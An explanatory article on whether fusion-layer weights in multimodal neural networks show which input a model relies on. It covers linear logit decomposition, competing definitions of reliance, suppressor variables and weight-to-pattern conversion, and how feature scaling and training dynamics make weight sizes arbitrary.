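# Fusion-layer weights as evidence of which input a multimodal model relies on

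## How a fusion layer combines inputs, and how its weights are read

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of input, such as the sound and picture of a video clip, or a chest X-ray and a patient's blood results. Many of these models process each input in a separate part of the network and combine the results near the end, in a fusion layer. This layer multiplies the results from each input by weights, which are numbers learned during training. The weights are easy to print out and compare, and researchers often take their size as a sign of which input the model relies on. For example, they would interpret large weights on the sound and small weights on the picture to mean that the predictions depend mostly on the sound.

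One practical reason to find out which input a model relies on is to catch shortcuts, where the model gets its results from an input that should not suffice. *A Review on Explainability in Multimodal Deep Neural Nets* (Joshi, Walambe and Kotecha, 2021) describes models for answering questions about images that exploit cues in the wording of the question, barely use the image, and give wrong answers with high confidence. *MIND* (2025), which presents a framework for making predictions from chest X-rays and health records, similarly reports a fusion model that tended to overfit the health records. A hospital that bought such a model for its reading of X-rays would want to know this.

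Another reason is that every extra sensor or scan takes time and money. In *Hierarchical Multimodal Fusion of Multi-Sequence MRI and Clinical Metadata*, Aşık, Yazıcı and colleagues (2026) compared models on 22 combinations of inputs to find out which of four MRI sequences a classifier for torn shoulder tendons needs. The best model left out a sequence, but its lead over the full set was not statistically significant. Reading the weights of a single trained model would take far less work, which is much of the method's appeal.

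### From encoder to logit

A *stream* is one kind of input together with the part of the model that processes it. Each stream has an *encoder*, a network that turns the raw input into a fixed-length list of numbers called a *feature vector*. The length can differ greatly between streams. In the shoulder study, each MRI sequence becomes 2,048 numbers, while the patient's age, sex, weight and similar details become 128.

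The fusion layer turns the feature vectors into one score per class, called a *logit*. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so most classifiers convert them to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which raises the constant *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two classes, a difference of 2 gives the higher-scoring class a probability of about 88%, whether the logits are 2 and 0 or 102 and 100. A stream that adds the same amount to every class's logit therefore doesn't change the probabilities, however large the amount.

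### Features or finished scores

In some models, the fusion layer receives the feature vectors from each input stream, joins them end to end into one long vector (concatenation), and has a separate weight for every number in that vector. In others, each stream first makes its own prediction, and the fusion layer combines only the predictions, often with a single weight per stream.

Aşık and colleagues built two versions of their model. One concatenates the MRI vectors and the clinical vector. In the other, each stream has its own logit, and the final logit is a weighted sum of these. The weights are learned, and a softmax keeps them positive and makes them add up to 1. Other models combine probabilities instead of logits. *Evidence-Guided Multimodal Risk Prediction Framework for Severe COVID-19 Outcomes* uses the formula α × P(records) + (1 − α) × P(CT scan), and its authors chose α by trying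 several values on validation data. They describe α as controlling the relative contribution of the two inputs, which is a claim about what a fusion weight measures.

Fusion designs are usually labelled early, intermediate or late, but papers define these terms differently. *Multi-objective optimization determines when, which and how to fuse deep networks* (Guarrasi and Soda, 2022) uses "early" only for joining raw inputs before the model starts and "late" only for combining the decisions of separate models. Joint fusion falls between the two, merging learned features inside a network and training everything together. The review *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* also counts the concatenation of independently extracted features as early fusion, while *VHealth-MFusion*, a pneumonia classifier, concatenates features and calls the result late fusion. The radiology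 review describes late fusion as easier to audit, but whether that applies to a given model depends on what its fusion weights multiply, which can't be determined from the label alone.

### Splitting a logit

Concatenation has a convenient property. Let *a* be the audio feature vector and *v* the video feature vector. A linear fusion layer multiplies the joined vector by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a constant for each class. The first columns of the matrix only ever multiply audio features, and the remaining columns only ever multiply video features. Call these two *weight blocks* A and V. The multiplication then falls apart into two sums:

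logits = A*a* + V*v* + bias

or, for any one class,

class score = (audio block × audio features) + (video block × video features) + bias.

Guarrasi and Soda give the same sum for any number of streams. The product of a stream's features and weights is its *logit contribution*. If the audio features are 2 and 1 and the audio weights for the class "dog" are 0.5 and 1.0, audio adds 2.0 to the score. If the video features are 4 and 0 and the video weights are 0.3 and −0.2, video adds 1.2. With a bias of −0.5, the logit is 2.0 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 2.7, so each part of it can be traced to audio, video or the bias.

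The split is exact under two conditions. The streams must stay separate until this layer. If an earlier layer lets them exchange information, as cross-modal attention does, the "video features" already carry sound, and the video term no longer belongs to video alone. (Training the encoders together does no harm here, so long as no information crosses between them when the model runs.)

The path from the fusion layer to the logit must also be linear. *VHealth-MFusion* fails this condition because it passes the concatenated vector through further layers with non-linear activations before the final classification. For example, a non-linear unit might add an audio signal and a video signal, subtract 1, and output the result or zero, whichever is larger. It outputs 1 when both signals are 1, but 0 if either drops to 0. The output of 1 depends on both signals together, so dividing it between them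 requires a further rule that the weights do not provide.

### Weight-based attribution

The logit contribution uses both weights and features. In *weight-based attribution*, researchers ignore the features and judge reliance on a stream by the size of its weight block, or by its single fusion weight if it has only one. A block may hold thousands of weights, so they first reduce it to one number, such as the mean of the absolute values, their sum (the L1 norm), or the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm). They often divide this number by the total over all streams to get a percentage share.

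The choice among these matters when streams have feature vectors of different lengths. Here is an invented case with four audio weights of 0.5 each and one video weight of 1.2:

| Summary | Audio | Video | Audio's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute weight | 0.5 | 1.2 | 29% |
| L1 norm | 2.0 | 1.2 | 63% |
| L2 norm | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |

For the same model, audio ranks first under one summary of the weights and second under the other two. For the shoulder study's concatenated vector, an L1 norm would sum sixteen times as many weights for one MRI sequence as for the clinical details.

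Weights also depend on the size of the numbers they multiply. Some researchers correct for this. *AV-SUPERB* (2023), a benchmark for audio-visual models, multiplies each layer's weight by the L2 norm of that layer's output before comparing layers. Some models compute a separate fusion weight, or gate, for each example, and the average gates can also be read as evidence of reliance. In *AGMNet*, a Parkinson's classifier, the average gates were higher for dopamine-transporter scans than for MRI. "Relies on" has more than one meaning, so two people can agree on the weights and still disagree about reliance.

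### The inference in published models

Guarrasi and Soda state explicitly that the higher a network's weight, the more it contributes to the combined classification. They used a chest X-ray and 34 clinical measurements to predict whether a COVID-19 patient would have a mild or severe outcome. An optimisation procedure selected three image networks and one clinical network from a larger pool. In the version they interpret, each network outputs a 1 for the class it predicts and a 0 for the other, and a single linear layer weights these outputs. The three image networks received 17%, 26% and 16% of the weight, and the clinical network received 41%. Because the image networks' weights add up to 59%, they concluded that images matter more than clinical data.

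This is a favourable setting for reading weights because every vote is 0 or 1, so no stream has larger numbers than another. Two problems remain. First, the total for images is a sum over three networks. The image networks average just under 20% each, less than half the clinical figure, and the authors point out that the clinical network has the highest single weight. Second, exactly one of a network's two votes is always 1, so adding the same number to both of its weights and subtracting it from the bias leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the weight sizes used to calculate the percentages. The difference between the two weights stays the same.

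The accuracies in the same paper mildly support its ranking. In cross-validation, the full model reached 79.75%, the image networks without the clinical one 76.09%, and the clinical network alone 74.87%. Accuracy therefore fell somewhat more without the images than without the clinical data. However, the clinical network was trained by itself for this comparison, so the result is better evidence of how useful each input is than of how the fused model uses it.

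Lachance, Godbout and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Visual Improvement After Macular Hole Surgery*, predicted which patients would gain at least 15 letters on an eye chart six months after an operation on the retina. They trained an image network on retinal scans (optical coherence tomography, or OCT) and fed its predicted probability into a logistic regression alongside four clinical features. They chose this form of late fusion because a logistic regression gives each input an importance, which they computed as the input's weight divided by the sum of all weights. Visual acuity before surgery had an importance of 59.1%, and the OCT prediction 9.6%.

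Lachance and colleagues standardised the clinical features, so that one unit means one standard deviation, but describe no such step for the OCT prediction. Correcting this seemingly serious flaw would probably strengthen their reading. A number between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5, so standardising the OCT prediction, with the fitted model otherwise unchanged, would at least halve its weight and reduce its share to about 5% or less.

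On the test set, the area under the ROC curve (a measure of ranking on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect) was 72.8 for the scans alone, 80.6 for the clinical features alone, and 81.9 for the two together, an improvement that was not significant. Lachance and colleagues suggest that the scans largely repeat what the clinical data already contain. This seems plausible, although the test set had only 17 patients. If they are right, the scans are informative but received a small weight because the stronger clinical features carry largely the same information.

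*Multi-Level Sensor Fusion with Deep Learning* (Vielzeuf, Lechervy and colleagues, 2018) describes CentralNet, in which each stream has its own network and a central network runs alongside them. At each level, the central network takes in a weighted sum of its own previous output and the streams' current features, with one trainable scalar weight for each term in the sum. The authors plot these weights as percentages and read them mainly as showing where fusion happens. Stream weights near zero after the first level would amount to early fusion, and central weights near zero until the last level would amount to late fusion.

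The percentages are harder to use as evidence of which stream matters. Vielzeuf and colleagues observe that, on a dataset of Italian sign gestures, the first-level weights reflect the dimensionality of the streams, which need not be related to how useful they are. On a dataset where the task is to guess a film's genre from its plot summary and poster, text alone scored far better than images alone (60.2 against 47.8 on the F1 measure), yet the weights favoured images at the first two levels and text only slightly at the last two. These results are compatible, because a fused model can make good use of a stream that does poorly by itself, but they give no single answer to whether text or images matter more. The last level's weights also don't divide the prediction between the streams, because one of the terms in the sum is the central network's own output, in which text and image are already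 mixed.

*A New Multi-Modal Data Fusion Framework for Delamination Detection*, a 2026 paper on finding hidden damage in concrete bridge decks, tracks the fusion weights of three sensor-derived streams through training and treats them as each stream's relative importance in the decision. Thermal images have the largest weight at first, but it falls steadily and another stream overtakes them. The authors suggest that this is because thermal images vary too much from bridge to bridge. They also note that the weights fluctuated around epochs 60 and 120 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when they unfroze more of the network for training, so the weights also partly reflect the training schedule.

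Two papers give some idea of how firmly the data determine such weights. In *Multimodal fused deep learning for drug property prediction*, Lu, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained three networks on three descriptions of the same molecules: a text string, a fingerprint of substructures and a graph of atoms and bonds. They then fitted one weight per network by five different methods, and read the weights as each network's contribution. Four of the methods gave the graph network little or no weight. The fifth, stochastic gradient descent, spread the weight more evenly on most of the datasets. On one set of solubility data, the graph network's predictions alone had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured values, and all five combinations had correlations between 0.93 and 0.96. Prediction errors differed more, and gradient descent had the lowest, so the choice of method did affect accuracy. But it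 also affected how much the graph network appeared to contribute.

*Federated Privacy-Preserving Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* offers a more direct test because it reports accuracy across a grid search of weights. The best weights were 0.35 for ultrasound, 0.30 for MRI and 0.35 for mammograms, with an accuracy of 93.10%. Equal weights gave 92.90%, and no setting in the permitted range changed accuracy by more than 0.30%. Because accuracy varied so little, the slightly lower weight on MRI doesn't justify ranking it below the other two.

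## What it means for a model to rely on an input

"The model relies on the audio" can mean at least four things:

- *Output reliance*: how much the trained model's output changes when someone changes the audio and leaves the video alone.
- *Performance reliance*: how much accuracy the trained model loses when someone removes the audio or scrambles it, for example by giving each clip the sound of another clip.
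- *Informativeness*: how well the audio alone predicts the label, whatever the model does with it.
- *Replacement value*: how much accuracy a developer loses by training a new model without the audio.

Output reliance and performance reliance describe a single trained model. Informativeness describes the data, and replacement value compares a model trained with the stream to one trained without it.

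Which of these to measure depends on the question. A hospital that suspects that its X-ray model relies on blood results needs output or performance reliance, because its question is about the model it has already bought. A clinic that wants to stop paying for one MRI sequence needs the replacement value, because it can retrain the model without that sequence. A researcher who wants to know whether a disease shows up on a scan at all needs to measure informativeness.

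### The argument in three premises

The step from "this stream has the larger weights" to "this stream matters more" needs three premises:

1. A larger weight means a larger contribution to the output.
2. A larger contribution means more reliance.
3. More reliance means that the stream matters more for getting the right answer.

Premise 1 can fail for several reasons, feature scale among them, but suppose for now that it holds.

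Premise 2 is close to true by definition if "reliance" means output reliance. When the streams stay separate until a linear fusion layer, changing the video changes the output by exactly as much as it changes the video's logit contribution. The exception is a contribution that never varies. If the video adds 5 to the "dog" score for every clip, its contribution is large, but swapping one video for another leaves the score unchanged. Output reliance therefore depends on how much the contribution varies across examples. Premise 2 is a much stronger claim if "reliance" means performance reliance.

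Premise 3 depends on what "matters" means, and the other three meanings can give different answers. The cases below are small enough to work out by hand. In each, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so guessing is right half the time. The model predicts the sign of its score, or picks a label at random if the score is 0.

### Two copies of the same information

Suppose the audio feature *a* and the video feature *v* both always equal the label, and the model computes

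score = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *v*.

Because *a* = *v*, the score equals the label whatever *w* is. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 3 and −2 give the same output on every real example, so accuracy is the same for every split. The penalty that developers put on large weights during training often determines which split the model learns. An L2 penalty, on the sum of squared weights, is smallest for the equal split. An L1 penalty, on the sum of absolute weights, is the same for all splits in which neither weight is negative.

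*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives a practical example of this using gene-activity data, where many inputs are correlated. The lasso, a regression with an L1 penalty, tends to keep a few inputs and drop their near-copies. To find more of the truly relevant genes with the lasso, the researchers needed an attribution method that spread credit across correlated inputs after the model was fitted. The elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties, had already spread the credit in its weights.

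The splits do differ once someone breaks the tie between the streams. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, scrambling the video costs no accuracy because the audio always outvotes it, while scrambling the audio brings accuracy down to 50%. With equal weights, scrambling either stream gives 75%, since the two cancel out half the time and the model has to guess. (If the developer replaced the video with zeros instead, the equal-weight model would lose nothing: its scores would halve, but their signs would stay the same.)

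The split of 3 and −2 is a counterexample to premise 2 for performance reliance. The video's contribution is two-thirds the size of the audio's and always favors the wrong label. Scrambling the video still doesn't reduce accuracy, because the audio's contribution always outweighs the video's.

Premise 3 fails here too. The model with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 relies far more on audio, in both its output and its accuracy. But the two streams are equally informative, and each has a replacement value of zero, because a new model trained on either one alone would be right every time.

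Real streams are rarely exact copies, but the drug-property networks of Lu and colleagues look like a milder case of the same thing.

### A label that needs both streams

Suppose each stream is +1 or −1 at random, and the label is +1 when the two differ and −1 when they match. This is the *exclusive-or* problem. Deciding whether a soundtrack belongs to a video has roughly this structure, since neither the sound nor the picture gives the answer by itself.

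Each stream has zero informativeness on its own here, but a model that has learned the rule is always right. Scrambling either stream lowers its accuracy to 50%, and so does retraining without one. Screening the streams one at a time and discarding those that predict nothing would eliminate both.

A linear fusion layer can't learn this rule. Its score is A*a* + V*v* + bias. The two cases where the streams differ have scores of A − V + bias and −A + V + bias, which add up to twice the bias. Both scores should be positive, so the bias must be positive. The scores for the two cases where the streams match also add up to twice the bias, but both should be negative, so the bias would have to be negative too, which is impossible. A logistic regression trained on these data would give both streams a weight of zero. Those weights describe that model accurately, but they would badly mislead anyone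 deciding whether the streams are worth collecting. A model that solves the task must mix the streams non-linearly somewhere, so its logit can't be split exactly between them.

Percentage shares are also a problem because there is no fixed total to divide between the streams. In this case, scrambling either stream lowers accuracy by 50 points, which adds up to 100 points, but the model is only 50 points better than guessing. With the two copies, the replacement values add up to zero, although that model is also 50 points better than guessing.

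### A stream that only cancels noise

Imagine two microphones in a room with a noisy fan. One picks up speech and hum, and the other, next to the fan, picks up only hum:

*x*₁ = signal + noise

*x*₂ = noise.

The best model subtracts the second recording from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. The fan microphone carries no information about the speech, but its weight is equal in magnitude to the other's. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor*. It carries no information about the label by itself, but it helps by cancelling noise in another input.

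In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) use this example with brain recordings, where the noise might be a heartbeat. They were worried about researchers who trained a classifier on brain activity and treated large weights as evidence of which brain regions were involved.

To compare the suppressor with the earlier cases, let the signal be the label and the noise be +1 or −1 at random. In the table, output reliance is the average change in the score when a stream's input is replaced with one from another randomly chosen example. The other measures are in percentage points of accuracy, and informativeness is measured relative to the 50% accuracy of guessing.

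| Stream | Weight | Output reliance | Performance reliance (scrambling) | Informativeness | Replacement value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies: audio | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Copies: video | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or: either stream | no single weight | 1.0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Suppressor case: *x*₁ | 1 | 1.5 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Suppressor case: *x*₂ | −1 | 1.0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The suppressor predicts nothing on its own, but the trained model is 25 points more accurate with it, and a developer who dropped it would lose the same 25 points.

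An uninformative input can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the average of one channel differs between the two classes and the average of the other doesn't. Their correlations with the label are 0.83 and 0.04. The noise in the two channels is linked, so when the uninformative channel goes up by 1, the informative one tends to go down by 2. Adding twice the uninformative channel to the informative one cancels this movement. The best classifier therefore gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, and its output's correlation with the label rises to 0.92. The ratio depends partly on scale, because the uninformative channel varies much less. If both channels had a standard deviation of 1, the uninformative channel's weight would still be a bit under half the other's.

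Health records probably contain suppressors too. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high.

It is less clear how often a whole stream acts as a suppressor. The stream would have to share noise with another stream, which is easy to imagine for two scans of a patient who moved but harder for a film's poster and plot summary. In a stream with hundreds of features, some could also be informative while others cancel noise, so the stream's total weight would combine the two roles.

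### Converting weights into patterns

Haufe and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of model. A *backward model* predicts the label from the measurements, as a classifier does. A *forward model* describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. They call the weights of a backward model *filters* and those of a forward model *patterns*, and argue that only patterns show where the signal is.

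For a linear model with one output, the pattern value of an input is, up to a common factor, its covariance with the model's output:

pattern of *x*ᵢ ∝ Cov(*x*ᵢ, output).

Multiplying the weight vector by the covariance matrix of the inputs gives all the values at once. With several outputs, the result must also be multiplied by the inverse of the outputs' covariance matrix. In the microphone example, the output is the pure signal. The speech microphone's covariance with it is the variance of the signal and the fan microphone's is zero, so the weights of 1 and −1 become a pattern of 1 and 0.

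If the inputs are uncorrelated, the conversion only multiplies each weight by its input's variance, so an input with zero weight also has a pattern value of zero. In this case, one can read the weights fairly directly after accounting for scale. Haufe and colleagues say that real brain data are hardly ever uncorrelated.

The conversion was tested on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where the true pattern was known. The recordings were 10% signal, 60% a distracting second source and 30% other noise. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The classifiers also consistently put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained no signal when the experiment was repeated. Finding the same large weights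 after retraining a model several times therefore doesn't show that those inputs contain signal.

Later papers turned the idea into a test for explanation methods. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, propose that a method should rate an input as important only if that input is statistically related to the label. Most of the methods they tried on synthetic images failed to distinguish suppressors from informative pixels. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact formulas for a two-input case. If *c* is the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, the best model's weight on the suppressor is zero only when *c* is zero, while the pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero. Setting the suppressor's weight to zero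 increases the squared error by an amount proportional to *c*², and shuffling the suppressor's values increases the error by twice as much.

The proposed test has a weakness in the exclusive-or case, where neither stream is related to the label by itself. A strict one-input-at-a-time test would classify both as unimportant. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) call the test a necessary condition for all the usual purposes of explanation methods, including the discovery of complex interactions between genes, but an exclusive-or interaction would fail it. One solution is to test pairs of inputs as well as single ones.

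Patterns also give one value per feature, whereas a fusion researcher usually wants one per stream. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to this. It covers models whose output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, and a late-fusion logit has the same form. Clark and colleagues divide the covariance between each function's value and the total by the variance of the total. For streams, the calculation would use each stream's logit contribution in place of its raw features. The fan microphone again gets zero, but the two copies remain a problem, because with weights of 3 and −2 they get values of 3 and −2. Clark and colleagues also warn that the separate functions can have arbitrary scales, and they fit a one-variable regression to each function to address this.

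One study applied its method to predicting deaths from hospital records and found a variable that was predictive by itself but that the model did not use in combination with the others. Another variable was somewhat informative, but the model used it in the opposite direction.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduces PatternLocal, a method for explaining non-linear models. It approximates the model around one example with a linear model, then uses the training data, giving nearby examples more weight, to convert the linear model's weights into a pattern. The conversion uses the linear model's output because using the true label would explain the task instead of the original model.

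Their demonstration combines the exclusive-or problem with a suppressor. Two inputs contain signals whose product determines the label, plus shared noise, and a third input, the suppressor, contains only the noise. The local weights on the suppressor are generally nonzero, but its pattern value is zero. This calculation assumes that inputs near the chosen example are correlated in the same way as in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood they would be almost uncorrelated, and the pattern would be close to the original weights, so the suppressor would generally have a nonzero value again. The result therefore depends on the size of the neighbourhood, which must also contain enough training examples for the method to work.

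### Whether the model depends on a suppressor

A good defense of weights is that a model that subtracts the fan recording does depend on it. If someone unplugs that microphone, the hum goes straight into the output. The weight of −1 correctly reflects this reliance, even though it is misleading about how informative the recording is.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues themselves list both inputs in the two-input case as influencing the model, and only one as related to the label. They argue that an input should be called "important" only if it is related to the label, because a doctor who sees that a model uses a patient's sex may wrongly conclude that the disease depends on sex. That is a reasonable worry about how people read explanations, but the model still depends on the input.

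Patterns have the opposite limitation, since they show how an input relates to the label but not whether the model relies on it. Haufe and colleagues show that for ordinary least-squares regression, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each input and the label, which anyone can calculate without training a model. The two copies with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same pattern value, although scrambling one ruins the model's performance and scrambling the other has no effect.

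Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) question whether a model really "uses" a suppressor, because when the noise itself changes, both inputs change together and the output stays the same. In the example, turning up the fan makes both recordings louder, and the subtraction still removes the hum. Output reliance as defined here instead concerns a change in one stream while the others are held fixed, such as unplugging one microphone. This makes it the right test for a broken sensor or a missing scan, but not for predicting how the model will behave in a noisier room.

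The same choice comes up with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes two versions. The interventional version breaks the correlations between inputs and credits only those the model uses, which makes it "true to the model". The observational version keeps the correlations, so an input can get credit for being correlated with one the model uses, which makes it "true to the data". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* concludes that the better version depends on the purpose, and that feature attribution works best when the inputs are independent.

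*Feature salience* (2026) examines image classifiers trained on pictures with watermarks. When watermarks were equally common in both classes, they could not help predict the class, but a model could still use them to correct the pixels they covered. Models trained this way did equally well on pictures without watermarks. Someone looking for shortcuts would have no need to reject or try to fix such a model for giving weight to the watermark, and a fix might make it less accurate.

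## Feature scale: why the same model can have different weights

A stream's contribution to the output is its weights multiplied by its features. The first premise of weight-based attribution, that a larger weight means a larger contribution, is therefore reliable only if the streams' features are of similar size. Nothing in an ordinary multimodal model ensures this. Two models that give the same output for every possible input can have very different fusion weights.

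### Rescaling a stream

Start with the linear fusion layer:

logits = A*a* + V*v* + bias.

Choose any positive number *c*. Multiply all the video features by *c* and divide all the video weights by *c*. The video's logit contribution becomes

(V / *c*)(*c* × *v*) = V*v*,

which is what it was before. The audio term and the bias haven't changed either, so every logit stays the same for every example. With *c* = 100, the video weights shrink to a hundredth of their size, and with *c* = 0.01 they grow a hundredfold. A researcher who calculates the video's share of the total weight could get any figure between 0 and 100%, and no prediction would change.

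If an encoder's last layer is linear, multiplying that layer's weights and biases by *c* multiplies the features by *c*. The same is true for positive *c* if the layer ends in a *ReLU*, a common non-linear unit that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Units whose output scales with their input in this way are called *homogeneous*. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) gives the general result that multiplying one layer of a homogeneous network by *c* and dividing another by *c* leaves the network's function unchanged. An encoder that ends in a sigmoid, which squeezes every number into the range from 0 to 1, can't rescale its features in this way. With linear or ReLU features, *c* can differ for each feature, so the weights within a block are no easier to compare than the blocks themselves.

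Both versions of the model produce the same logits from the same audio and video. Scrambling the video therefore changes their outputs by the same amount and reduces their accuracy equally. Since the two versions have the same output reliance and the same performance reliance, a number that differs between them, such as the L2 norm of the video block, can't be a measure of either.

People who use regression know this as a problem of units. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, predicts the logarithm of men's earnings from their height. The slope is 0.024 if height is in inches, 0.00096 if in millimetres and 1549 if in miles. Readers can see the unit, so they wouldn't conclude that height matters more in miles. Encoder features have no units, so readers of a fusion layer can easily miss that the size of a weight depends on the feature's scale.

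### When the weights and the contributions disagree

Suppose a model computes a single score from one audio feature and one video feature:

*z* = 2*a* + 0.5*v*.

The audio feature has a weight of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across the data, so its contribution to the score has a standard deviation of 1. The video feature has a weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 4, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 2. Although the audio weight is four times as large, replacing a clip's video with another clip's would typically move the score about twice as far as replacing its audio, provided that the two features have distributions of the same shape.

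The table shows what happens when someone rescales the video feature and adjusts its weight to match. All three rows describe the same model.

| Video feature multiplied by | Audio weight | Video weight | Audio's share of the weights | Spread of contributions (audio, video) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 1, 2 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1, 2 |
| 1/16 | 2 | 8 | 20% | 1, 2 |

The spread is a better guide here than the average norm of the features, which also counts any part that never varies.

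### Adding the same weights to every class

The weights of a classifier that ends in a softmax can also change without changing its output. Adding the same vector *u* to the video weights of every class adds the same amount, *u* · *v*, to every logit for a given clip, and an equal shift in all the logits doesn't affect the probabilities.

The norm of the block does change. With two classes and one video feature, weights of 1 and −1 have an L2 norm of about 1.4. Adding 10 to both weights gives 11 and 9, which have a norm of about 14.2, but the model's predictions are identical.

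Centring the weights fixes this by subtracting each feature's average weight across the classes, which turns 11 and 9 back into 1 and −1. The centred weights have the smallest L2 norm of all the equivalent versions.

How much this matters depends on how the model is trained. *MMCosine* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a paper on audio-visual classifiers, gives the gradient of the softmax loss for each logit as the probability of the class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. These gradients add up to zero over all classes, so plain gradient descent leaves a feature's average weight across classes at its random starting value. An L2 penalty shrinks that average towards zero. If the random starting weights are small, the distortion is probably minor, but optimisers that choose a separate step size for each weight, such as Adam, don't keep the average fixed, and centring takes one line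 of code.

### Blocks of different sizes

The earlier example with four audio weights and one video weight showed that the choice of summary can change the ranking of streams with different numbers of features. A summary can also change when the stream's contribution doesn't. Suppose an encoder outputs one video feature *x*, and the fusion layer gives it a weight of 1. If the encoder instead outputs 100 copies of *x*, each with a weight of 0.01, the contribution is still *x*. The L1 norm of the block is still 1, but the L2 norm falls to 0.1 and the mean absolute weight to 0.01.

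The L1 norm has the opposite problem when a block's features are uncorrelated. If those features all have the same standard deviation, the standard deviation of the block's contribution is that value times the L2 norm of the weights. If the features are instead perfectly correlated and the weights have the same sign, it is that value times the L1 norm. Real features usually fall between these two cases, so neither norm is right in general, and the mean is wrong in both cases.

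The number of features can determine the ranking before training begins. In the shoulder study, each MRI sequence has 16 times as many features as the clinical details. If a developer draws all the fusion weights at random from the same distribution, the block for one MRI sequence starts with about 16 times the L1 norm and 4 times the L2 norm of the clinical block. Anyone comparing trained norms should at least subtract this initial difference or report its size.

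### What training does to the freedom to rescale

Theory supports part of one defense of comparing weights, which is that nobody rescales a trained model. Training ends with one of the equivalent sets of weights, and if the same rule always determined which one, the weights might be comparable.

Consider the simplest possible stream, with a raw input *x*, one encoder weight *e* and one fusion weight *w*, so that it contributes *w* × *e* × *x* to the logit. Let *g* be the rate at which the loss changes with the logit. The gradient for *e* is *g* × *w* × *x*, and the gradient for *w* is *g* × *e* × *x*. Under *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, each weight moves against its own gradient. The squares of the weights then change at the rates

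d(*e*²)/d*t* = 2*e* × (−*g* × *w* × *x*) = −2*g* × *e* × *w* × *x*

d(*w*²)/d*t* = 2*w* × (−*g* × *e* × *x*) = −2*g* × *e* × *w* × *x*.

The two rates are equal, so *w*² − *e*² never changes. Du and colleagues generalize this to whole networks, proving that the squared norm of each hidden unit's incoming weights minus the squared norm of its outgoing weights stays constant during training. Summing over the units in a layer shows that the difference between the squared norms of adjacent layers' weights is also constant. Du and colleagues also extend this layer result to networks with missing or shared connections, including convolutional networks.

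In a fusion model, a video feature's incoming weights belong to the last layer of the video encoder, and its outgoing weights belong to the video block. If all these weights start small, the difference between their squared norms starts small and stays small. The video block should therefore have about the same norm as the last layer of the video encoder, and likewise for audio. The theorem doesn't relate the video block's norm to the audio block's.

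Weight decay, the usual name for an L2 penalty on all the weights in a network, leads to the same balance by another route. Rescaling a stream by *c* changes the penalty on its last two layers to

*c*² × (encoder layer norm)² + (fusion block norm)² / *c*².

The product of these two terms is the same for every *c*, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Until the norms match, training can lower the penalty without changing the predictions. *PathProx* (2022) states that at a minimum of the penalised loss, each homogeneous unit's input and output weights have equal norms. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) includes the biases, stating that at any local minimum, the squared norm of a layer's weights plus that of its biases equals the squared norm of the next layer's weights. An encoder layer with large biases is therefore followed by a fusion block with a larger norm.

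Reaching the minimum can take a long time. *On regularization of gradient descent, layer imbalance and flat minima* (2020) analyses a chain of single weights trained with weight decay. The weights first move towards a set of solutions that fit the data, then drift along that set towards more balanced ones. The drift is slow when the decay is weak. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999999 on top of the ordinary update, and halving the gap between two squared norms takes about 350,000 steps, far more than many fusion models train for.

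### Why balance is not enough

Suppose that training does balance every stream. In the example *z* = 2*a* + 0.5*v*, let *a* and *v* now be raw inputs, each passing through one encoder weight and one fusion weight. Balance makes the two weights in a stream equal, so the fusion weights are √2 ≈ 1.41 for audio and √0.5 ≈ 0.71 for video. The ratio has shrunk from 4:1 to 2:1, but audio still has the larger weight, even though the video contribution varies twice as much. Balancing removes the freedom to rescale inside the network, but the weights still depend on the units of the raw inputs. If the developer had standardised both inputs first, the overall coefficients would be 1 for audio and 2 for video, and the fusion weights would be 1 and 1.41, correctly giving video the larger weight.

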